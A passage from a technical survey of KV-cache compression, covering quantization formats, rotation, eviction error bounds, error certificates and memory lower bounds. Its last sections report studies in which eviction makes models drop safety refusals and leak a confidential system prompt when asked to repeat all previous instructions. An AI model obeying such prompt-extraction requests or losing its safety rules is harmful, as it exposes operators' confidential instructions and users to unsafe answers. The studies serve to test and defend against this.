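| Cache | Qwen3-8B, MATH algebra problems | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.26 | 76.75 |
| 4-bit keys and values | 88.46 | 76.09 |
| 2-bit keys and values | 47.29 | 63.58 |
| The same, first 32 tokens exact | 74.92 | 71.04 |
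| The same, with 4-bit values | 82.50 | 72.38 |
| The same, with 4-bit keys instead | 87.92 | 76.62 |

Leaving the first 32 tokens unquantized recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on the algebra problems. This fits the observation about attention sinks, because an error in a sink's key disturbs the weights of all the other tokens. Giving extra bits to the keys rather than the values then restored almost all of the remaining lost accuracy.

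Only some parts of a key need the extra precision. Each component's error is multiplied by the matching component of the query, and Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) show in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* that queries are far larger in some channels than in others. Xia and colleagues use a measure that takes less compute, the average size of each key channel. Their method stores the channels with the largest averages at 4 bits and the rest at 2.

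### Eight-bit floating point

The quantizers so far space their levels evenly. A floating-point format spaces them in proportion to the size of the number, as scientific notation does. It uses one bit for the sign, some for the exponent (a power of two) and the rest for the mantissa (the digits). Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, define two 8-bit versions whose names give the division of the bits:

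| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4m3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) |
| e5m2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁶ (about 0.000015) |

Rounding changes a number within a format's normal range by at most about 6 percent in e4m3 and about 12 percent in e5m2. In e4m3, the toy key becomes roughly (0.203, −0.313, 0.102, 12.0). The outlier doesn't make the other numbers less precise, because each number has its own exponent. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend e4m3 for a model's weights and intermediate results, which include keys and values, and e5m2 for the gradients used in training.

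The range of e4m3 is fairly narrow, so software can multiply a tensor by a scaling factor before conversion to bring its largest number close to the format's maximum of 448. Numbers still too large are reduced to that maximum. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) describes a model of 27 billion parameters in which only 16 layers have a KV cache. With the scaling factor left at 1, an FP8 cache changed no task score by more than the variation between random seeds, but perplexity at 32,000 tokens rose by 0.13, and by 0.41 in a version whose weights were also stored in 4 bits. Calibrated scaling factors removed 83 percent of the 0.41 increase.

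FP8 isn't safe for every model, though. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), a reasoning model from the Qwen2 family solved only 1.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems with an FP8 cache in every layer, and its perplexity was 231 instead of 6.27. With the same kind of cache, a Llama-based reasoning model solved 67.0 percent and Phi-4 solved 76.0 percent. The Qwen2 models fail this way when the first layer is quantized along with the rest. So an auditor can't use the number of bits alone to judge how much the cache has degraded, even at 8 bits.

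### Rotating vectors before rounding

Another way to deal with outliers is to spread them out by rotating the keys. If a server multiplies every key and query by the same rotation matrix, their dot products stay the same, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their lengths or the angle between them. The matrix is the same for every token, regardless of position. In a head with 128 numbers per key, a suitable rotation turns a single outlier of 12.0 into 128 contributions of about 1.06, since 12/√128 ≈ 1.06. This reduces the range of values and therefore the quantization step.

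TurboQuant (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) randomly rotates each vector before quantizing it. If the vector is long, its rotated components follow nearly the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the original vector was, so the best levels can be computed in advance, without any data. *PolyKV* (2026) lists the eight levels for 3 bits as ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152 for a standard bell curve. The levels are closer together near zero, where most values fall.

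For vectors of length 1, Zandieh and colleagues calculate that their quantizer has an expected squared error of about 0.36 at 1 bit, 0.117 at 2 bits, 0.03 at 3 bits and 0.009 at 4 bits. They also prove that no b-bit quantizer can keep the error below 4^(−b) for all vectors, and that their quantizer's error is always within a factor of about 2.7 of this limit.

However, attention scores are dot products, and levels that minimise this error make dot products systematically wrong. A second version of TurboQuant therefore takes one bit from the main code and uses it to store a sketch of the remaining error. This makes the dot product correct on average, though any single score can still be too high or too low.

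Rotation doesn't help every key. Shao and colleagues divided keys into pieces of 32 numbers and compared the largest number in each piece with the piece's typical size. Rotation increased the error in about one in six of the most uneven tenth of pieces. It increased the error in about two thirds of the flattest tenth, because mixing numbers of similar size can produce an unusually large one. Their method, FlagRot, tries each piece with and without rotation and records which version it kept. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the transformation to calibration data, separately for keys and values.

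### What "near-lossless" rests on

Most of the evidence supports storing keys and values at 4 bits. In *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (2026), Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks with adjustable length. The model scored 84.2 percent with a 16-bit cache, 84.0 at 8 bits, 83.7 at 4, 81.4 at 2 and 47.8 at 1. For larger models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a 4-bit floating-point cache retained a median 99.36 percent of accuracy over 35 benchmarks, compared with 99.52 percent for an 8-bit one (FP8). But both configurations also had quantized weights, and the reference model used an FP8 cache, so these figures don't compare either cache with a full-precision one.

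*TurboAngle* (2026) calls its compression near-lossless at about 6.6 bits per number on Mistral 7B, where perplexity rose by only 0.0014. However, it measured this on one collection of Wikipedia text and did not test tasks or long contexts. As with sliding windows, a good perplexity score is weak evidence that the model can still use its whole context. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding* warns that quantization can also remove a model's safety refusals while perplexity hardly changes.

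Zandieh and colleagues claimed "absolute quality neutrality" for TurboQuant at 3.5 bits. In their tests, with the cache at a quarter of its size, Llama 3.1 8B found a sentence hidden in documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens as well as it did with the full cache. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, it averaged 50.06 at both 3.5 bits and full precision, with small losses on some kinds of task offset by small gains on others. At 2.5 bits the average was 49.44, but the score for summaries, also a weak point of SnapKV, fell from 26.55 to 24.80.

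Later work makes the claim look less general. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a reimplementation of TurboQuant that matched the reported results only after its developers left the first two and last two layers unquantized. *Dual-QK* (Whang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested TurboQuant at about 3.1 bits on a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B. The model scored 0.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 98.0 percent with the full cache and 92.5 percent with KIVI. All the quantized methods in that comparison also skipped 40 percent of the query's channels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of TurboQuant. Its rotation makes channels harder to skip safely because it spreads a query's important components across all of them.

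Claims that 2-bit quantization preserves quality have weakened as tests have become longer. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that KIVI kept almost the same quality at 2 bits on the Llama, Falcon and Mistral models of the time. Xia and colleagues then found that the score of a model that writes long solutions fell from 88.26 to 47.29 on algebra problems. A reasoning model reads its own earlier steps from the rounded cache, so an error in one step can cause more errors in the next.

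Quantization can also lower scores on long inputs. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Shao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.7 with a 16-bit cache, 62.3 with KIVI at 2.5 bits and 65.2 with FlagRot at the same size. However, a hybrid model with a KV cache in only 16 of its 64 layers showed no measurable loss on LongBench with KIVI, so results from one architecture may not generalize to another.

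At around 1 bit, researchers mostly use vector quantization instead of rounding each number separately. It stores a group of numbers as the index of the closest entry in a codebook of typical vectors. With 256 entries for every 8 channels, the index takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per channel. With Cheong and colleagues' method, which uses about 1.25 bits in total, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.21 on six general tests, against 63.94 with the 16-bit cache. A reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored nearly the same on science problems (73.65 against 73.99) but fell from 74.44 to 56.67 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

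*LoopVQ* (2026) compresses cached keys and values to half a bit per number in looped transformers such as Ouro, which cache every pass through their repeated layers. With this method, Ouro 1.4B averaged 50.80 on five reasoning and coding tests, compared with 56.43 with the full cache and 15.65 with an ordinary codebook method at the same rate. The result may not carry over to ordinary transformers, because the repeated passes probably share a lot of information that a codebook can exploit.

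Dzikanyanga and colleagues instead left the 1-bit cache unchanged and trained a small add-on that detects when the model's next-token probabilities look unreliable and corrects those of the leading candidates. RULER accuracy rose from 47.8 to 83.2 percent. The attention heads still read the same 1-bit entries, so a good answer from such a system is weak evidence that the cache held a precise record of the text.

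### Blurred rather than missing

Quantization, unlike eviction, keeps an entry for every token, in the right order, so a head can still attend to a token that seemed unimportant when it arrived. But it loses some information. In the toy key, three different numbers became one, and no later computation can separate them again. If two tokens differ only in details smaller than the quantization step, a head may be unable to tell them apart. Xia and colleagues therefore overstate the advantage when they say that quantization "preserves all contextual information".

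An auditor could describe what an evicted cache is missing by listing the tokens dropped from each head, although the surviving entries may hold traces of them. A list of missing tokens cannot describe a quantized cache, because each stored number has its own small error, and Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token. With per-channel scales, the error in one token's key also depends on the other tokens in its group, so the same instruction can be rounded differently in two conversations. The effect of these errors depends on the query. In the toy example, a query that is nonzero only in the fourth component would produce exactly the right score with the badly rounded key, while the query (2, −2, 1, 0) gives the token half its proper weight.

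## What theory says about the size of the error and whether it can be known

For one attention head at one step, the error from deleting tokens has an exact formula, and the error from rounding keys has an upper limit. A server can calculate that limit while it runs, but after ordinary eviction it can't apply the formula because it has deleted some of the inputs.

### The error from deleting tokens

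Let m be the evicted attention mass, meaning the share of attention that the deleted tokens would have received from the current query under a full cache. The kept tokens have an average value, weighted by attention, and so do the evicted ones. The head's output with a full cache combines the two averages:

full output = (1 − m) × kept average + m × evicted average

After eviction, the softmax rescales the remaining weights, so the head outputs the kept average alone. Subtracting it from the full output gives the eviction identity:

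full output − compressed output = m × (evicted average − kept average)

Suppose a head attends to five tokens with weights 0.50, 0.06, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.25. For simplicity, each token's value is a single number: 1, 10, 5, 5 and 4. The full output is 3.05. If the server evicts the second and third tokens, m is 0.10. The evicted average is (0.06 × 10 + 0.04 × 5) / 0.10 = 8, and the kept average is (0.50 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.90 = 2.5. The head now outputs 2.5, which is too low by 0.10 × (8 − 2.5) = 0.55.

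If the evicted average had also been 2.5, the error would have been zero no matter how much attention the server had discarded. Rules such as H2O and SnapKV rank tokens by attention, which is meant to keep m small but does not account for the gap between the averages.

Li and colleagues derive the identity in *MOMENTKV* and measured both factors in Llama 3 8B, with H2O keeping 128 of 4,096 tokens. The evicted attention mass averaged less than 0.08, but the head outputs were off by more than 20 percent on average, and by over 60 percent at the worst points in the shallowest layers. The evicted and kept averages pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Two perpendicular averages of equal length would produce an error of only about 12 percent at a mass of 0.08, so the evicted average was probably often the longer of the two.

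Taking the values into account can improve eviction in some cases. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, replaced SnapKV's ranking with one based on how much deleting each block of tokens would change the output, and tested it on 96 combinations of task, model and cache budget. Scores rose in 72.6 percent of the combinations where SnapKV had scored below the full cache, and in 32.4 percent of the others.

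### The error from rounding keys

Rounding a key changes its token's attention score. *FAD-KV* (2026) uses a standard inequality to bound this change. The score error is at most the length of the query times the length of the key's rounding error, divided by √d. The previous section's toy key, (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 12.0), became (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 12.0) when all four numbers shared one scale. Its rounding error has length 0.64 and the query (2, −2, 1, 0) has length 3, so the score error can be at most 0.64 × 3 / 2 = 0.96. The actual error was 0.70.

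Suppose that rounding changes no token's score by more than Δ. A token's attention weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens. Rounding multiplies the numerator and each term of the sum by factors between e^(−Δ) and e^Δ, so the sum also changes by a factor in that range. The numerator and denominator can change in opposite directions, so the weight changes by a factor between e^(−2Δ) and e^(2Δ).

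| Largest score error Δ | Factor on any weight | A weight of 0.50 could become | A weight of 0.04 could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.033 to 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7.39 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.006 to 0.24 |

With Δ = 0.1, the head still attends to roughly the same tokens, but with Δ = 1, a token that held half the attention may lose almost all of it. *FAD-KV* also shows that the absolute changes in the weights sum to at most 2Δ. This bound adds no information at Δ = 1, because the sum can never exceed 2.

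A server can calculate limits like these for the request it is serving, because it can measure a key's rounding error when it stores the key and has the query when it reads the key back. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a system that does this. It keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the accelerator and the 16-bit originals in system memory. When its checks suggest that rounding has distorted a head's attention, it uses the originals instead. The originals are as large as an ordinary full cache, so the method saves accelerator memory but not memory overall.

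The limits are often far higher than the true error. *WitCert* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores a few numbers per key that describe its rounding error, and uses them to calculate an upper limit on how much attention could have moved between tokens. The limit was informative at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it could be more than a thousand times the true figure, and at 1 or 2 bits it ruled nothing out, because it allowed for all of the attention having moved. The measurement was still useful for deciding when to fall back on uncompressed keys. On difficult RULER tasks, using it this way raised the score of a model with a crude FP8 cache from 22.8 to 79.7.

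Wei and colleagues considered an earlier formula that passed 32,256 checks but was wrong. The checks compared averages over batches of queries, which hid the failures. For two equally weighted tokens with score errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the formula gave a limit of 0.006, but 0.05 of the attention had moved.

### From one head to the text

Even a tight bound on one head's error doesn't limit the change in what the model writes. The head's output goes into the residual stream, so an error there can alter the queries, keys and values of every later layer. Errors from many heads can add up or cancel. When Wei and colleagues compressed the keys of one layer at a time, none of the model's 28 layers caused any loss by itself. The failures came from errors that accumulated across layers.

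The model then chooses a word from the probabilities. *Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression* (2026) points out that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change the top choice. If "send" has a probability of 0.401 and "wait" has 0.399, moving 0.003 from "send" to "wait" makes "wait" the top choice.

Wei and colleagues observed this in 1,000 runs of Qwen2.5 7B with an 8-bit cache. They checked about 100 million times whether attention had moved further than its calculated limit, and it never had. Yet 62.9 percent of the outputs diverged from those of the 16-bit cache, typically around the 22nd token.

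A large attention error can also be harmless. If one word has a probability of 0.99, the model will probably choose it despite the error. Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that a compressed cache sometimes scores higher than the full one. An auditor who knew the error in every head would still have to rerun the model to find out whether the error changed the answer.

### Why a server can't measure its own eviction error

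Wei and colleagues' method doesn't work for eviction, because an evicted token leaves no rounded key to compare with the original. They list eviction as an open problem. In *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) proved that the problem can't be solved for the usual eviction rules if the server has only what it kept.

Their Theorem 1 concerns rules that are deterministic and ignore the values when choosing tokens. H2O, SnapKV and StreamingLLM all fit this description. For any method of estimating the error from the retained information, and for any number M, there are two caches that give the server identical information but have true errors more than M apart. The proof is short:

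1. Take any cache and let the rule choose which tokens to evict.
2. Add the same vector to the value of every evicted token. The rule ignores values, so it still evicts the same tokens.
3. The kept keys and values, the scores and the past queries are all the same as before. The head's output and any estimate of its error are therefore the same too.
4. The full-cache output has moved by m times the added vector. Making that vector longer makes the true error as large as one likes.

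In the five-token example, suppose the second token's value had been 1,010 instead of 10. The head would still output 2.5 after eviction, but the correct output would be 63.05. The error would be 60.55 instead of 0.55, and nothing in the cache would show the difference.

Using the length of each value vector in the eviction rule doesn't help. Xie and Alanwar point out that rotating the evicted vectors changes the full output but leaves their lengths the same.

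The paper also demonstrates the theorem in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a rule that keeps the highest-scoring tokens (top-k). Across six random shuffles of the evicted values among the evicted tokens, the true error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, a factor of 64, while every statistic the server could compute from the retained entries stayed exactly the same.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out an estimate that is reliable for every possible cache, but not a signal that is often right. It also allows the evicted values to be anything, whereas in a real model the weights and the text determine them. Someone with the transcript and the model could therefore recompute the information the server has lost.

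### Keeping tokens at random

Xie and Alanwar's remedy comes from survey statistics. A pollster who picks people at random, with known probabilities, can estimate the average for the whole population and the likely error of that estimate. If the pollster interviews only the people who seem most important, they can't tell from the answers how everyone else differs.

The method always keeps the highest-scoring tokens, along with four attention sinks and the 32 most recent tokens. It makes a separate random choice for each remaining token, keeping it with a probability π that rises with its score. The server stores π with each token it keeps.

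A token kept with probability π = 0.25 represents about four tokens like it, so the head multiplies its weight by 1/π, or 4. The software does this by adding log(1/π) to the token's attention score before the softmax.

Suppose the server keeps the second and third tokens of the earlier example with probability 0.5 each. There are four equally likely outcomes, and the full-cache output is 3.05:

| Tokens that survive the draw | Output with the correction | Output without it |
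|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.50 | 3.05 |
| Second only | 3.38 | 2.97 |
| Third only | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Neither | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average | 3.02 | 2.78 |

The corrected output is nearly right on average, though any single draw can be well off. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes this as a trade between bias and variance. A deterministic rule has no variance, since it gives the same answer every time, but it can be wrong by the same amount every time. (The paper also proves that choosing the best tokens to evict is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to find them even with all the information.)

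The retained tokens also give an estimate of the squared error:

estimated squared error = (1/N²) × Σ ((1 − π)/π²) · a² · |v − y|²

The sum covers only the tokens that survived the random draw. For each token, a is e^score and v is its value. The head's corrected output is y, and N is the sum of a/π over everything in the cache. The estimate is large when tokens that were unlikely to survive get a lot of attention and have unusual values, because the server has then probably deleted others like them.

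If only the second token in the example survives, the formula gives a typical error of 0.55, and the actual error is 0.33. If neither survives, the sum is empty, so the estimate is zero, although the actual error is 0.55. The estimate is steadier in a real cache, which keeps many more tokens, but it can still miss a rare token that mattered a lot.

Xie and Alanwar turn this estimate into an error certificate, an upper limit on the relative error that should hold at least 90 percent of the time. They checked it against the full cache in Qwen2.5 1.5B for 12,096 combinations of layer, head and query. The true error was within the limit in 96.9 percent of them when an eighth of the cache was kept, 97.2 percent with a quarter and 97.7 percent with half. On twelve other models, the figure was between 98.1 and 99.7 percent. The limit was usually about three times the true error, so it is better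 for ranking steps by damage than for measuring the damage.

This coverage was measured in experiments. The proof applies to a simplified version of the error and doesn't guarantee a particular coverage for a finite cache.

### When the server knows the question

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the certificate predicts wrong answers as well as attention errors. They generated about 74,000 answers with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using documents up to 6,000 or 16,000 tokens long. Before they had the main results, they registered seven claims and stated what would refute each.

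The table compares accuracy under question-aware and question-blind compression. The figures are percentages for the longer documents, averaged over the four models, with a quarter of the cache kept.

| Task | Full cache | Top-k, question-aware | H2O, question-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.5 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| MuSiQue | 26.0 | 25.8 | 18.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 20.5 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| Passage retrieval | 82.0 | 81.8 | 44.5 |

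Question-aware eviction barely reduced accuracy here, and random retention did about as well as top-k. Question-blind eviction made the model fail on 40 to 58 percent of the examples it had answered correctly with the full cache. Average scores fell by less because eviction also corrected some wrong answers. On artificial retrieval tasks, question-blind eviction made the model fail on 70 to 100 percent of the examples it had previously answered correctly, at every length from 6,000 to 125,000 tokens.

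The models could answer some of these questions from memory, which might have masked damage from question-aware eviction. The researchers repeated the comparison using only questions that the models got wrong without the document. The failure rate for question-aware eviction rose by only about one percentage point, so memory doesn't explain the good result.

Four of the seven registered claims failed. The most important of these was that the certificate would predict wrong answers. Xie and Alanwar scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They had set a minimum of 0.6 for the certificate, but it scored 0.555 on the shorter documents and 0.572 on the longer ones. The model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, scored 0.73 to 0.80.

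Confidence also worked for ordinary eviction rules, scoring 0.83 on the shorter documents at detecting failures that H2O or SnapKV had caused. The researchers therefore go too far in calling these failures silent. They base that description on signals from inside the cache. Most of these were no better than guessing, but one, the share of importance scores that the server had evicted, reached 0.67 for both rules. These results are consistent with Theorem 1, because a signal can be right fairly often without being reliable for every cache.

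Confidence couldn't identify which wrong answers eviction had caused. When Xie and Alanwar tested both measures on wrong answers alone, the certificate scored 0.749 on the shorter documents and 0.727 on the longer ones, while confidence scored 0.542 and 0.469. A model may be unsure because a question is hard or because the relevant text is missing, and its confidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

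### The thirty-turn assistant

Xie and Alanwar tested the certificate on fifty simulated assistant conversations of thirty turns, in which the user mentions one personal fact per turn, such as a door code or a flight number. They cut the cache to 10 percent, about 320 tokens, and asked Qwen2.5 7B six questions about each conversation. With top-k eviction, the model answered 9 percent of the questions correctly, while a system that used the certificate answered 97 percent correctly.

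The certificate system did so well because it still had access to the full cache. Whenever the certificate reached 1, meaning that the error might be as large as the output, the system discarded its answer and generated a new one from the full cache. This happened for 95 percent of the answers, so in this experiment the certificate detected heavy damage, but the recall came almost entirely from the full cache. In a sample conversation with 15 percent of the cache kept, the top-k system gave a made-up wifi password with 97.7 percent confidence. The certificate system also produced a made-up password, but flagged it and then gave the correct one.

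With more of the cache kept, the warning often failed to appear even though the model still couldn't answer. With 25 percent kept, the certificate typically stayed below 1, while the model answered only 13 to 23 percent of questions under both top-k and random retention. In shorter, ten-turn conversations, the certificate system's accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with a tenth of the cache kept to 35 percent with three tenths kept, because it relied on the compressed cache more often.

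The same pattern appeared on LoCoMo, a set of long, real conversations between two people. When the server kept a quarter of the cache, the certificate never reached 1, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.206, compared with 0.297 with the full cache.

Xie and Alanwar explain that the model had lost individual facts, which the certificate doesn't measure. This is probably the empty-sum problem again. If a door code had a low score when the server compressed the cache, the random draw usually removed it, and the surviving tokens didn't indicate that the code would matter. The certificate also averages over many heads, while only a few may look up a given fact. One head in layer 22 predicted failures better than the average did.

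The certificate compares the head's output with what the full cache would have produced, and a model with a full cache can be wrong, so a low certificate doesn't mean that an answer is true. The assistant experiments also came after the registered study, so the researchers had not committed in advance to what would count as success.

### How small a cache can be

Knowing the question also helps in theory. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method that knows nothing about future queries can't beat random sampling by more than a constant factor. The hard examples are caches of only 2K tokens that the method must reduce to K. A method that knows which queries will come can compress these same caches without error.

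The theorem assumes that attention can be sharp enough to pick out a single token. For a cache of 1,024 entries and keys of 128 numbers, the proof needs key and query vectors with lengths of up to about 71. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives typical lengths of 15 to 20. Vectors much shorter than 71 can pick out one token among a thousand, so the gap may come from the method of proof, but strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover models with vectors of typical length.

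In a small test on very long documents, Haverbeck and colleagues cut Qwen3 32B's cache from 130,944 entries to 6,152. Random sampling and SnapKV both scored 34.26 percent, compared with 37.04 percent for the full cache. The standard errors were about 4.6 points, too large to establish a difference between any of the three.

Haris and Onak (2025) proved a lower bound on memory in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*. For n tokens with keys and values of d numbers each, any method that has at least a 9 in 10 chance of approximating attention well needs on the order of d × min(n, e^d) bits. When d = 128, e^d is far larger than any practical n, so the bound is on the order of n × d bits.

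Their proof uses the cache to send a message:

1. Alice has a table of n × d bits. She feeds n tokens to the compression method, using each row of the table as one token's value and giving the tokens nearly perpendicular keys.
2. She sends the method's memory to Bob, who wants to know one bit.
3. Bob enters a long query that points along the key for the right row. Nearly all the attention goes to that token, so the output is close to its row and he can read the bit.
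4. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants. An established theorem says that her message must then contain on the order of n × d bits, and so must the memory.

The bound still allows a lot of quantization. It requires about one bit per number in the values, up to a constant, while a 16-bit cache uses 16 bits for each of those numbers and as many again for the keys. But the bound implies that a cache that stops growing while the conversation continues, as H2O's does, cannot work for every text and every later query.

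The proof also assumes that d is large enough relative to the logarithm of n. With the proof's constants, a context of 131,072 tokens would require each key to have more than 1,100 numbers, while keys in Llama 3.1 8B have 128. These constants are probably loose, so the theorem is better evidence about how memory must grow than about the smallest safe cache for a particular model.

Other bounds depend on the lengths of the keys and queries. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) nearly closes the gap between the memory known algorithms use and the minimum any algorithm needs. For methods that don't know the query, *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* gives a memory requirement that grows as e raised to the product of the two lengths divided by √d. When both lengths are 15, this factor is over 400 million, more than the number of tokens in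 any ordinary context. The guarantee is then useless in practice, because storing the whole cache would take less memory.

These worst cases use keys that point in all directions. The keys of real models lie in a fairly narrow cone, so their caches may be much easier to compress than the bounds suggest.

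## Controlled experiments on instructions lost to eviction

Researchers test whether eviction makes a model stop following instructions by deleting cache entries and comparing the answers with those from a full cache. The early evidence was anecdotal. In *No Token Left Behind*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7b-chat under H2O with half of the cache kept. In one example, the model gave a harmful answer instead of refusing, despite safety instructions in the system prompt. In another, it had to name a topic from a long series of earlier dialogues, and it named one that had never come up.

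The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a danger. The examples don't show how often it occurs or which tokens H2O had deleted. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a test in which the prompt lists random labeled strings and the model has to return the string with a given label. They also tried keeping the tokens that H2O would have deleted, but storing them at low precision. The table gives accuracy in percent.

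| Share kept at full precision | Rest deleted | Rest at 2 bits | Rest at 3 bits | Rest at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 43.2 | 84.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 25 percent | 10.6 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 20 percent | 4.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Keeping low-precision copies of tokens instead of deleting them restored nearly all the accuracy lost to eviction. With 20 percent of the tokens at full precision and the rest at 3 bits, the cache was 36 percent of its original size and the model made no mistakes. When half of the tokens were deleted instead, the cache used more memory and the model scored 43.2 percent.

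The missing entries caused the failures, but the experiment doesn't quite show how. A rough copy restores both some of a token's content and its share of attention, which eviction would have spread over the other tokens. With random strings, the content probably matters more, since the model can't guess them.

### Some instructions fail sooner than others

A model can follow an instruction without being able to quote it, so results on random strings may not carry over to instructions. Chen and colleagues tested instructions directly in a study from October 2025, published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They ran StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and key-norm scoring on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, keeping from 100 down to 10 percent of the cache entries. They compressed only the entries of the prompts, not those of the answer.

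The prompts contain nine classes of instruction, including language, length, punctuation and required keywords. With StreamingLLM, accuracy fell at a different rate for each class. In prompts with several instructions, Llama 3 almost always answered in the requested language when little of the cache was missing, but its accuracy on this class fell quickly as more was evicted. Any traces the language instruction left in other tokens' entries weren't enough to keep the model following it.

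Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different rates. An instruction may depend on a few tokens, such as the name of the language, and fail as soon as those are gone. Or the eviction rule may remove more entries from one instruction than from another.

To separate these, they ranked the classes by accuracy under the full cache and again at each share kept. The rankings drifted apart sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with only one. An instruction that has the prompt to itself can't lose its place to another, so uneven eviction probably explains part of the difference. (Prompts with several instructions may also simply be harder.)

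### Confidentiality and a task in one prompt

Chen and colleagues then built system prompts that combined a task instruction from the same collection as before with a 56-word confidentiality instruction. The confidentiality instruction told the model to help customers but to answer any question about its instructions with "I can't assist with that request." The server compressed only the system prompt, using question-blind compression, which was the more damaging kind in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

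The user then sent one of two messages. An ordinary request tested whether the model followed the task instruction, and a request to repeat all previous instructions tested whether it kept them confidential. The researchers measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, which takes the longest series of words that the answer shares with the protected text, in the same order but with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the text. If 12 words of a 20-word text appear in the answer in the right order, the score is 0.6.

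When the confidentiality instruction came first and most of the cache was kept, the models leaked very little. As less of the cache was kept, they generally still followed the task instruction but began to reveal it when asked. With StreamingLLM, leakage rose sharply. It fell again once very little of the cache was left, because the model no longer had enough of the task instruction to repeat.

StreamingLLM can produce this rise and fall. Suppose, for example, that each instruction has 75 tokens and the cache keeps the first four tokens of the prompt plus the most recent ones.

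| Share kept | Tokens left of the confidentiality instruction | Tokens left of the task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 75 | 75 |
| 80 percent | 45 | 75 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 71 |
| 10 percent | 4 | 11 |

With 50 percent of the cache kept, the model can attend to nearly all of the task instruction but only four tokens of the instruction to keep it secret. With 10 percent kept, little of the task instruction remains for the model to reveal.

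The leak would look like plain disobedience in the transcript, which would show a clear instruction not to disclose the text, a direct request for it, and an answer that disclosed it.

### Which instruction loses its entries

The researchers also measured how much of each instruction the eviction rules kept. When the confidentiality instruction came first, every rule that preserved task performance kept a large share of the task instruction and a smaller share of the confidentiality instruction. The difference was especially large with StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the two rules under which the system prompt was most likely to leak.

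Chen and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for each rule. StreamingLLM keeps recent tokens by design. SnapKV chooses which tokens to keep based on attention from the prompt's last tokens, which here belonged to the second instruction and probably attended little to the first.

H2O also favoured the second instruction. In the original H2O, early tokens have longer to accumulate attention in their running totals, but the version in this experiment divides each total by the number of later tokens. Tokens tend to attend to their neighbours, so an early token gets a low average. Two servers running "H2O" could therefore favour opposite ends of the same prompt.

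TOVA tended to keep more of the confidentiality instruction in either order, and the researchers speculate that its commanding language attracts attention. Key-norm scoring came closest to an even division but slightly favored earlier text. It still caused a lot of leakage and poor task performance, so an even division doesn't help much if the rule deletes the words that carry the meaning.

When the researchers put the task instruction first and the confidentiality instruction last, the models soon stopped following the task instruction. The pattern didn't reverse completely, and it varied with the rule and the model. One sentence in the paper swaps the shares of the two instructions that were kept in this order, but it conflicts with the appendix and these results, so it is probably a slip. An operator who puts the most important rules at the top of a system prompt would therefore tend to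 lose them first under StreamingLLM, SnapKV or this version of H2O.

### Protecting words or dividing the budget

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs, neither of which adds entries to the cache. The first always keeps the 13 words of the confidentiality instruction that contain the order not to disclose and the exact sentence to reply with. The second divides the budget between the two instructions in proportion to their lengths. In the 75-token example with half the cache kept, this would leave 39 tokens of the confidentiality instruction, including the four initial ones, and 36 of the task instruction.

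Each repair's score is half the gain in task accuracy plus half the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over settings that kept 30 to 60 percent of the cache.

| Eviction rule | Protected words, Llama 3 | Protected words, Qwen2.5 | Equal shares, Llama 3 | Equal shares, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
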